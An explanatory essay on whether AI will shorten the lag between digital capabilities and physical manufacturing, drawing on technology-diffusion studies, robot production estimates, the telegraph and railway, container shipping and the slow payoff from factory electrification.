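# The lag between intellectual and digital capabilities and physical manufacturing, and whether AI will shorten it

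## What lags behind what

In several technological revolutions, new knowledge and new ways of handling information spread well before people rebuilt factories, transport and construction around them. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be creating a similar lag. In late 2026, AI systems do expert work in mathematics, programming and computer security, while robots still do little general manual work. Researchers disagree about how long this lag will last and how its end would affect the production of physical goods.

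Mathematics offers one measure of digital capabilities. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. A day later the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified the proof as correct after running it through several independent checking programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No mathematician yet fully understands the argument, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million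 for a solution, has not decided whether to pay, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Earlier, in September, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, again with a Lean version, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code and the written paper do not match. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

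Robots are at a much earlier stage. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and customers mainly wanted them for research or marketing. Newer counts are higher but vary. For the first half of 2026 alone, WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives roughly 19,100 shipments worldwide, and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives more than 22,000, each using data from a different market research firm. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid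 or a shipment. Even the highest figure is tiny compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

### Four different delays

People use the word "lag" for at least four things, and evidence about one of them can be poor evidence about another.

| Delay | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | someone invents a technology | a given country or industry uses it |
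| Payoff lag | a firm, industry or country adopts the technology | its productivity measurably rises |
| Capability gap | AI can do a kind of work at a computer | AI can do comparable work with physical objects |
| Build-out lag | engineers have a working design | factories produce it at large scale |

Suppose a biscuit factory buys its first robot arm in 2026, to lift trays from the oven to the packing line. Manufacturers were already making robot arms in large numbers in the 1990s, so if the country's other biscuit makers are equally late, the adoption lag in its biscuit industry is more than thirty years. The arm does not raise output per worker immediately, and may even lower it at first, because fitters have to move the packing line and staff have to learn when to step in. If output per worker rises measurably in 2029, the payoff lag is three years.

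Suppose an AI system can write the arm's control program and plan the week's production, but cannot make the arm clear a jam of broken biscuits and wipe down the belt, as the night shift does. This capability gap lasts until a robot somewhere can do that kind of work. If a laboratory demonstrates such a robot in 2031, the factory must still wait for somebody to produce it in quantity, and that wait is the build-out lag.

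The four delays overlap, so their figures cannot be added into one total. For a new machine, the adoption lag contains most of the build-out lag, because people cannot use the machine until it is made. For an old one, such as the tray-lifting arm, the build-out ended long ago, and the remaining delay comes from cost, habit and the layout of the building. Unlike the other three, the capability gap concerns what is possible anywhere, even in a single laboratory. History is a useful guide to adoption and payoff, but less so to the capability gap, because neither the telegraph nor the early computer went from doing expert work by itself to doing physical work.

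### How one delay can shrink while another grows

Faster progress can shorten some delays while lengthening others. The capability gap widens whenever software gains more years than robotics does. In an example with invented numbers, AI at the present pace would do all office work by 2036 and all manual work by 2046, a gap of ten years. If AI sped up research in both fields, but software research more, those dates might become 2029 and 2042. AI would then do all manual work four years sooner, but the gap would grow to thirteen years. If AI also helped engineers plan production lines, the build-out lag might fall from six years to four in the same period.

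*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, gives three reasons to expect software to gain more. First, the office tasks that matter most, above all AI research, are less varied than physical ones. Second, office work leaves plenty of records of how people do it, whereas data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. Third, virtual tasks avoid the friction of real objects.

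The note also gives rough rates of improvement. The computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years. Gains in chips and algorithms multiply, so together they imply a doubling about every eight months, which is faster than even the fast end of the range for robots. But the robot range is little more than an informed guess, and Forethought published the note with a warning about its methods.

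MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call the general pattern "asymmetric acceleration". Speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. To illustrate this, they ask the reader to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its inventions, but with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect research to speed up most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

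Their main worry is human decision-making, but the same reasoning applies to construction. Suppose a factory takes 24 months to build and a new generation of AI appears every 12 months. The factory's design is two generations old on opening day. If AI then halves the construction time to 12 months, but new generations appear every three months, the design is four generations old. The delay has halved in calendar time but doubled when counted in AI generations. Some disputes over whether industry is "falling behind" come from mixing these two measures.

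### General-purpose technology, AGI and the two explosions

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use and that prompts further inventions in them. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. Screws don't qualify because, although nearly every industry uses them, they don't prompt further inventions in each one. An industry may have to wait for the further inventions before it benefits much from the original technology. If AI is a general-purpose technology, the biscuit factory's gains may depend less on the AI model than on redesigning ovens, conveyors and jobs around it.

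Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. A useful one for questions about industry is AI that can do essentially all work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt a similar standard from earlier work, which requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Neither definition requires physical abilities, but some others do. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question about the first general AI system whose criteria include robotics tests as well as mental ones. Forecasts for remote-work AGI and for the Metaculus question therefore concern different events, and the time between those events is roughly the capability gap.

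An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. This cycle can be fast because software is easy to copy. Forethought expects developers to be able to run millions of copies of a powerful system as soon as they have trained it, whereas millions of robots would take years to make even with a perfected design.

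An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical production that comes from automated factories and robots building more of themselves. Machines already help to make machines, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that no such explosion has happened because machines have always needed people to work alongside them. When a society adds equipment without adding workers, the shortage of workers comes to limit output. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, the economy could mine materials, make parts and build new factories and power stations without being limited by the number of workers.

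Forethought imagines an array of factories that could together reproduce the whole array, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would have to copy itself. Both explosions remain hypotheses, and one could occur without the other. AI might improve itself very fast while robots stayed clumsy or governments refused permission to build.

### Closing the gap and raising growth

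The capability gap closes on the day AI can do with objects what it already does on a screen. In many arguments, people confuse that date with the rate at which physical output grows, although either can change without the other.

Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. A quantity that doubles every T years grows at a yearly rate of 2^(1/T) − 1. The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years, according to Forethought, or about 12 per cent growth a year. Forethought tentatively estimates that in the early period of fully automated robot production, doubling would take about a year, or 100 per cent growth a year.

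Closing the gap would not by itself take the economy from the lower rate to the higher one. Even if robots matched human hands in 2035, total output might hardly change for years, either because few of the robots existed or because mines and power grids could not expand as fast as robot factories. Production of humanoid robots has lately doubled every six months, but from so small a base that it adds almost nothing to the world's physical output.

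Physical output could also rise a great deal without closing the gap. Forethought describes a stage in which AI systems direct human labourers, watching them through phone cameras and sensors and advising each one in real time. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, multiplying a twofold gain from better individual work, a threefold gain from better-run organisations and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, and rounding the result. The organisational gain looks especially uncertain, since the best firms may owe part of their lead to equipment and location, which advice cannot supply. Even the full tenfold gain would happen only once, and further growth would depend on something else, such as robots that build robots.

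### Three views and the facts that divide them

Some researchers expect industry to catch up within years, because AI would soon lead to capable robots, which would build more robots. The main proponents are MacAskill, Moorhouse and their colleagues at Forethought, although they too expect industry to start growing later than software and to grow more slowly at first.

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford University and several co-authors expect the tasks that improve most slowly to hold the economy back. Production needs many tasks at once, so these "weak links" limit total output however fast the other tasks improve.

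Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They think the pace depends on how quickly people and organisations can change their habits, rules and equipment.

Much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact, including whether AI can do manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse see control (teaching robots to move as flexibly as people do) and cost as the two main barriers. In March 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but noted that it was improving rapidly. If control stays hard, the need for human hands will remain a bottleneck, and even very fast progress in software would do little to remove it.

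Construction speed matters as soon as capable robots exist. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would realistically take at least six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries, with ordinary human managers and workers in charge. An industrial explosion needs many rounds of building, so whether AI could cut these times is close to the centre of the dispute between the first two camps.

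How much time automated design saves depends on how much of a project is spent on design rather than on testing, permits, deliveries and pouring concrete. If design takes up a share d of the project's duration and AI makes it instantaneous, the whole project runs 1/(1 − d) times as fast. That is about 1.4 times as fast if d is 30 per cent, and ten times as fast if d is 90 per cent.

Favourable answers to all three questions would weaken the second view most. They would weaken the third less, because a biscuit maker who can order a capable, cheap and quickly built robot still has to decide to buy it, and many biscuit makers waited thirty years before buying the robot arm.

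## Have information technologies spread faster than heavy industry?

The telegraph, the telephone and the computer had shorter adoption lags on average than railways, steel and electricity, but the difference is modest and has large exceptions. The evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) and later work that built on it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimated that countries adopted new technologies on average 45 years after their invention, which is longer than the thirty years biscuit makers took to buy a robot arm.

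### How economists estimate an adoption lag

Hardly anybody recorded when the first tractor reached each country, so economists work backwards from later statistics on use, such as the number of telephones or the tonnes of steel made in one type of furnace. In Comin and Hobijn's model, use climbs steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. Apart from the effects of national income and a general trend, the logarithm of use rises in proportion to ln(t − τ − D), where t is the current year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The slope of that term is 1/(t − τ − D), so the curve is ten times as steep five years after arrival as it is fifty years after. If the curve is steeper in one country than in another in the same year, the technology probably arrived there later.

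In the working-paper version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, for example, Comin and Hobijn (2008) date the invention of the steamship to 1788. They infer from the shape of each country's adoption curve that the United States adopted steam and motor merchant ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. In 2026, the World Intellectual Property Organization published a further update, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by its economists Fink, Menéndez and Raffo. It added mobile networks, solar and wind power, and electric cars, for a total of 31 technologies, and found an average lag of 41 years.

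The table gives the mean lag in years for each technology. A dash means that the study did not cover it.

| Technology | Invention | 2008 | 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information** | | | | |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 56 | 46 | 51 |
| Postal service | 1840 | – | 43 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 49 | 51 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
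| 2G mobile network | 1991 | – | – | 8 |
| 3G mobile network | 2001 | – | – | 7 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | – | – | 2 |
| **Transport** | | | | |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 110 | 119 |
| Railways, passengers | 1825 | 101 | 73 | 78 |
| Railways, freight | 1825 | 83 | 69 | 75 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 36 | 39 |
| Trucks | 1885 | 40 | 37 | 38 |
| Aviation, passengers | 1903 | 34 | 26 | 28 |
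| Aviation, freight | 1903 | 44 | 42 | 41 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | – | – | 37 |
| **Industry and energy** | | | | |
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | – | 130 | 117 |
| Bessemer and open-hearth steel | 1855 | – | 68 | 66 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 47 | 49 |
| Electric-arc steel | 1907 | – | 48 | 48 |
| Synthetic fibre | 1924 or 1931 | – | 29 | 37 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 16 | 13 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | – | – | 56 |
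| Wind power | 1978 | – | – | 23 |
| **Farming** | | | | |
| Tractor | 1892 | – | 57 | 65 |
| Fertiliser | 1910 | – | 43 | 48 |
| Harvester | 1912 | – | 36 | 35 |
| **Medicine** | | | | |
| Kidney transplant | 1954 | – | 14 | 14 |
| Liver transplant | 1963 | – | 19 | 19 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | – | 13 | 13 |
| MRI scanner | 1977 | 5 | – | – |

These figures are much rougher than they look. The researchers discard estimates that are imprecise or that date adoption well before invention, which left Comin and Mestieri with only 1,189 of 1,841 country-technology pairs. The telegraph average covers 30 countries and the tractor average covers 87, so the two describe different sets of countries. The MRI figure comes from 12 countries, nearly all of them rich.

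Estimates for individual countries can be badly wrong. The 2008 version by Comin and Hobijn puts Britain five years behind the world average for passenger railways, which implies that Britain adopted them in about 1931, though it had opened the first public steam railway in 1825. This is probably because the British figures start too late to show the steep early climb. Comin and Mestieri also lack British data for that phase, so they use German data to estimate the general shape of the railway curve. Averages over dozens of countries are more reliable, but even there a difference of a few years between two technologies means little.

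### Allowing for the date of invention

Later inventions of every kind have spread faster. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag was, on average, 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology appeared. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Comin and Mestieri (2014) review research in *Technology Diffusion* which found that consumer goods in the United States took less and less time to reach a quarter of potential buyers over the twentieth century.

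Half of the information technologies in the 2017 data date from 1973 or later, whereas the newest heavy-industry technology, oxygen steelmaking, dates from 1950. A simple comparison of averages would therefore make information technologies look faster just because they are newer.

A rough correction is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the 25 median lags in Comin and Mestieri against year of invention. The fitted lag falls by about 1.2 per cent for each year later that a technology was invented. The next table compares the predicted lags with the actual medians.

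| Technology | Predicted from invention year | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 73 | 45 |
| Postal service | 69 | 45 |
| Telephone | 45 | 52 |
| Personal computer | 14 | 14 |
| Mobile phone | 14 | 16 |
| Internet | 13 | 7 |
| Railways, passengers | 82 | 78 |
| Bessemer and open-hearth steel | 58 | 69 |
| Electricity | 42 | 49 |
| Cars | 40 | 33 |
| Tractor | 37 | 65 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 19 | 13 |

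On this calculation, the six information technologies have lags about a quarter shorter than the other nineteen, after adjusting for invention date. The whole advantage comes from the telegraph, the post and the internet. The telephone had a longer lag than its invention date predicts, by about as much as electricity, which also needed a wire to every customer. Six technologies is a very small sample, and leaving out the telegraph and the internet would remove more than half of the difference.

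The date a technology arrives in a country is also a poor guide to how intensively the country uses it. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the average country uses a technology about 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries do, after allowing for income and arrival date. The figure is 47 per cent for the internet and 34 per cent for telephones, compared with 48 per cent for electricity and 27 per cent for cars, so information technologies have no clear lead.

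### Telegraph and railway

The telegraph and the railway are the best historical pair for comparing the spread of information technology and heavy industry, because they appeared within about a decade of each other and both can be measured in miles. American railways grew from 23 miles of line in 1830 to about 2,800 in 1840 and 9,000 in 1850, according to the Census Bureau's historical series. Samuel Morse opened his telegraph line from Washington to Baltimore, about 40 miles long, in 1844. Six years later the country had roughly 12,000 miles of telegraph line, more than the railway network had reached after twenty years of growth, and by 1852 it had about 23,000.

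The telegraph also crossed the United States faster than the railway. Crews closed the last gap in the telegraph line to California in under four months in 1861, whereas the transcontinental railway took about six years to build and opened in 1869. A railway needed graded land, bridges, iron rails and locomotives, while a telegraph line needed poles, wire, batteries and operators. A railway cost tens of thousands of dollars a mile, perhaps a hundred times as much as a telegraph line.

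However, the telegraph spread quickly in America and Britain largely because of the railways. Telegraph companies ran their wires along cleared railway routes and put operators in stations, and railway managers used the wires to keep trains from colliding on single tracks. The railways' help seems to have been useful but not essential. By 1856 the colonial government in India had about 4,000 miles of telegraph, while the country had only a few hundred miles of railway.

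So the telegraph probably would have spread faster than the railway anyway, mainly because it required so much less material. Any light, inexpensive machine would have the same advantage, whether or not it handled information.

### The internet and the industrial robot

General Motors began using the first industrial robot in 1961, at a plant in New Jersey. Twenty-two years later, in 1983, the world had fewer than 100,000 industrial robots. That same year, the research networks that became the internet adopted a common set of rules for exchanging data, which the adoption studies count as the internet's invention. Twenty-two years after that, in 2005, about a billion people, or roughly one in six, were online, according to the International Telecommunication Union. By 2025, about six billion were.

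The number of factory robots has kept growing, but slowly. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted about 4.7 million in 2024. Its world average for 2023 was 162 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers.

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because everyone might want an internet connection, whereas no factory needs a robot for each worker, and nobody knows how many robots would be enough. Counting the firms that use each technology avoids part of this difficulty. A Census Bureau survey found that only about 2 per cent of American firms used robots between 2016 and 2018, while about a third bought computing from cloud providers, though many firms have no use for either.

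Robots have spread slowly partly because of their technical limits. Early robots could weld or lift the same part in the same place all day, and car makers bought them for that. But they could not handle soft, mixed or badly placed objects, so most employers had no use for them. Those employers needed more capable robots, and greater enthusiasm would not have shortened the wait.

### Two heavy technologies that spread quickly

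Container shipping doesn't fit the claim that heavy industry spreads more slowly than information technologies, because it spread across the world in less than three decades. In April 1956 Malcom McLean, an American trucking businessman, sent 58 steel boxes from Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. To get the full benefit of containers, ports had to install new cranes and clear storage yards, and shipping lines had to order new ships. Even so, the share of countries with a container port grew from about 1% in 1966 to most countries by 1983.

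That puts the median lag below 27 years, and possibly well below. The line fitted to the other technologies predicts a 17-year lag for any technology invented in 1956, so containers probably didn't spread much more slowly than their date implies, despite the construction they required. Dock productivity also rose quickly, from 1.7 tonnes per worker per hour in 1965 to about 30 by 1970.

Several things helped shipping containers spread. They made loading much cheaper. Marc Levinson's history *The Box* (2006) reports an estimate of under 16 cents a ton to load McLean's container ship, against $5.83 for loose cargo on an ordinary ship. A fairly small number of port authorities and shipping lines could make the decision to adopt containers for a whole country. International standards fixed the size of the boxes, and ordinary trucks and railway wagons could carry them inland on existing roads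 and tracks.

Oxygen steelmaking, in which steelmakers blow pure oxygen through molten iron, spread about as fast as the personal computer. Its lag is 13 to 16 years in all three studies, about the same as the computer's, although the computer came 23 years later and should have benefited from the faster spread of technology in that period. The comparison somewhat favors steel, because the steel figures can include only countries that make it. Comin and Mestieri have data on 36 countries for the oxygen furnace and 62 for the computer. Even so, steel companies replaced very large and expensive plants in less time than many countries took to get the telephone.

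Some fast-growing economies adopted the furnace late. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 estimates, Japan and Britain adopted it seven years ahead of the world average and the United States eight, while other rich countries were on average only two years ahead. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, as a group, were eight years behind the world average, although only two of the four had usable figures. The same group adopted the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet within about two years of those other rich countries.

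### Borrowed networks and uneven starting dates

In the most recent estimates, Fink and colleagues find lags of 2 years for 4G mobile networks and 7 for 3G, against 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. They conclude that digital technologies spread faster, which is probably true, but part of the gap comes from how they measure the lags.

The lags for 3G and 4G start with the first sale of the service to the public, in Japan in 2001 and in Norway in 2009. The lag for solar power starts in 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon cell that was far too expensive for ordinary electricity supply, and the lag for electric cars starts with a 1973 General Motors prototype. The solar and electric-car lags therefore include decades of engineering that the mobile figures leave out. The 4G lag would be a good deal longer if it started with the first laboratory work on its radio methods.

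The measures also differ. The mobile series count everyone within range of a network's signal, whether or not they own a phone, while solar power is measured by the electricity generated. An operator can cover a city with 4G by adding equipment to masts that already carry 3G, and the city's whole population is then counted at once.

Information technologies have repeatedly relied on existing infrastructure in this way. Early internet users dialled in over telephone lines that companies had spent a century laying, and telegraph lines followed the railways. Information technologies appear to spread quickly when others have already built the physical infrastructure they need. Those that need a new physical network, as the telephone did, spread at about the same pace as electricity.

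All of these technologies also need hardware. An internet connection is useless without a computer or a phone, which factories have to make in large numbers. This hardware spreads more easily because it is small and cheap per user, comes ready to use, and does not require the buyer to rebuild anything. A tractor costs a poor farmer many years' income, which may be one reason its lag is almost twice what its date predicts.

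### From seventeenth-century science to the cotton mill

The same argument often includes a longer gap, between science and factories. Isaac Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, but Richard Arkwright did not open his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford until 1771, and most British workers were still outside factories decades later. This looks like a lag of a century or more between knowledge and industry.

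Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks the knowledge was essential. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he separates knowledge of how nature works from knowledge of how to make things. Before the eighteenth century, craftsmen often found techniques that worked without understanding why, so they had little idea how to improve them, and progress soon stopped. Scientific societies, encyclopaedias and public lectures then made useful knowledge easier to find and brought scholars into contact with craftsmen. In his account, the gap was the time it took for a broad enough understanding to develop and reach people who could use it.

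In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that machines that saved labour and burned fuel were profitable in Britain and almost nowhere else, because British wages were high and British coal was cheap. He calculates that a spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine with many spindles, returned nearly 40 per cent a year to a British buyer and under 3 per cent to a French one, so French spinners who knew all about the jenny could still be right not to buy it. Early steam engines wasted so much fuel that they were worth using mainly beside coal mines. They became profitable elsewhere only after British engineers had cut their fuel use.

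Allen accepts that the steam engine depended on seventeenth-century discoveries about air pressure, although he sees little science in the cotton machines. Mokyr, in turn, accepts that incentives matter. But Mokyr argues that understanding was scarce in the years before 1770, whereas Allen argues that people had little reason to spend money on the machines.

Later evidence is mixed. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, most of them women, earned very little, which weakens the case that expensive labour prompted the spinning machines. Mokyr, Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda argue that British workers earned more partly because they were healthier and more skilled. If so, their labour was not so expensive for what it produced. Supporting Allen, Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke found that European cities near coalfields grew faster, but only after about 1750. Coal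 clearly mattered, but because it had always been in the ground, the date also fits Mokyr's view that people first had to learn how to use it.

The century between Newton and the cotton mills is weak evidence about how fast information technologies spread, because an adoption lag starts with a working invention, and for most of that century nobody had invented the machines. It does show that a delay can end because prices change, without any new knowledge. If Allen is right about the spinning jenny, much of what looks like slow learning was a sensible decision not to buy machines that weren't yet profitable.

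### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, reached consumers faster than any other technology in these datasets. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and had roughly 500 million monthly users by the middle of 2023. Fink and colleagues report that the United States' share of world traffic to generative AI services fell from more than 70 per cent at first to about 25 per cent within a month, and later settled near 20 per cent.

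Later counts are higher. OpenAI claimed more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated that about 16 per cent of people worldwide used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in an August 2025 survey that about 55 per cent of adults under 65 in the United States used generative AI, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. The share using a personal computer was about 20 per cent three years after the first mass-market model, and the equivalent figure for the internet was about 30 per cent.

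The comparison is slightly unfair to the older technologies, because a household had to pay well over a thousand dollars for an early personal computer, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free. For its users, generative AI is purely a borrowed-network technology, which runs on devices and connections they already have, but its suppliers have to build data centres.

In the same survey, about 37 per cent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, but it took up under 6 per cent of all working hours. Adoption figures don't measure how much a technology is used. A company counts as an adopter even if each employee asks a chatbot only one question a week, just as a country with a few thousand telephones did.

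The history therefore supports a narrower claim, that technologies people can use cheaply on equipment they already own have spread faster than those that need a new machine or network for each user. Information technologies are more often of the first kind. A heavy technology can also spread quickly when the savings are large and a few buyers can make the decision, as with shipping containers. On average, the lag for information technologies has been about a quarter shorter, a difference that would have cut electricity's median lag from 49 years to about 37. That is too small to leave industry generations behind. Some of the longest delays began after adoption, in factories that already had electric motors or computers but were still laid out for the older technology.

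## Why factories took decades to use electricity and computers

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half the power that drove machinery in American factories, yet output per hour of work had grown more slowly over the previous ten years than in the 1890s. It then rose by 72 per cent over the next ten years. Economists often cite this delay as the main example of a payoff lag, largely because of the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) compared it with the disappointing early results of computers. Edison's light bulb was about as old in 1900 as Intel's first memory chips were when David wrote. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power and only about 3 per cent of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay that discusses David's work.

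### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change from the journals and lectures of engineers who took part in it. Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and turning it used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room stopped. Owners often built mills with several floors to keep the shafts short, and fires could spread through the belt holes between floors.

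From 1883, some owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but left the rest of the factory unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver.

In the 1890s, factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Managers could stop one group while the others ran, and could put related operations in one workshop. A factory typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal after the change. But fuel was at most about 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of total costs.

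Engineers then gave each machine its own motor, which they called unit drive. This was expensive because it often required five to seven times as much motor capacity. A group motor only had to meet the average demand of machines that rarely all worked hard at once, while an individual motor had to meet its own machine's peak. But unit drive let owners remove the shafts. Workers could place machines in the order in which the product needed them, and spent less time carrying parts back and forth. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. Operators could keep each machine at a steady speed, and builders could extend the plant while production continued.

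In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, said that factories that switched to electric power often produced 20 or 30 per cent more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The figure may be too high, because Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors and he relied on manufacturers' own estimates. But even a third of that gain would have been worth far more than the savings on coal.

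Factories needed new buildings to get the full benefit of electricity. A factory without drive shafts could have lighter walls and a single storey, and materials could move through it in a straight line. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), American firms had the chance to build such plants in the 1920s, when investment was high.

### The surge of the 1920s

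The table shows electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery and two productivity indexes for American manufacturing. The figures come from Devine, except the 1889 share, which is calculated from his horsepower totals.

| Year | Electricity's share of factory drive | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
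| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electricity's share rose by about 28 percentage points in the decade to 1919 and by 25 in the decade to 1929, but output per hour rose by 12 per cent in the first decade and 72 per cent in the second. The number of motors therefore cannot explain the surge by itself, but the way factories used them might. Devine thinks unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. Nobody counted at the time, so he infers this from textbooks, the design of machines and the growth of electricity companies. Power capacity per unit of capital also rose by 36 per cent in the 1920s, as it would if factories were replacing a few large motors with many small ones.

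Total factor productivity measures output relative to capital and labour combined. David and Wright report that in American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a cause that affected nearly all of manufacturing.

Electricity was probably not the only such cause. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, which had brought more than a million people a year before 1914. After 1920 the hourly industrial wage, relative to prices, was 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright argue that these practices reinforced the effect of electrification, because a breakdown or a careless worker did more damage in a plant where materials moved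 quickly.

The industries that adopted unit drive most also improved their productivity most. From this pattern, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) estimates that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s, about half of the acceleration. But the comparison can't show that the motors were responsible, because an industry with fast-growing sales would have built new plants anyway, and those plants would have had modern managers as well as modern motors.

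Other countries had similar surges. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the war to 1.9 per cent in 1924–37, and in Japan it reached 4.3 per cent in the 1920s. Purely American causes, such as the immigration laws, are therefore less likely to fully explain the American surge. But British wages had also jumped, so the British case does little to separate the effect of electricity from that of expensive labour.

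### Why owners waited

David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old factories that were still worth running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steam-powered mill costs $100,000 a year to run. Its owner paid for the building and shafts long ago and could sell them for almost nothing. A new electric mill with the same output would cost only $80,000 a year to run, but interest and wear on the new building would add $30,000. Switching would raise the owner's yearly cost to $110,000, so the owner keeps the old mill. A newcomer with no mill would pay about $30,000 a year for either building, making the total $110,000 for electric and $130,000 for steam, and so builds the electric one.

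Electricity companies had more success selling to firms that were building new factories than to firms that already generated their own power. At least one shoe factory in Maine still drove its machines from line shafts in 1962. In Japan, many small weaving workshops had never owned a steam engine, so they went straight from hand looms to electric ones. By 1930, Japanese industry had switched to electricity more fully than American industry.

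The shape of the buildings added to the delay. An owner could fit motors to a five-storey mill at modest cost but could not turn it into a single-storey one, so many owners installed motors in their old buildings and got little of the benefit. The machines also had to change, because they had been designed for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for individual motors. As late as 1928 a textbook described built-in motors as only a trend.

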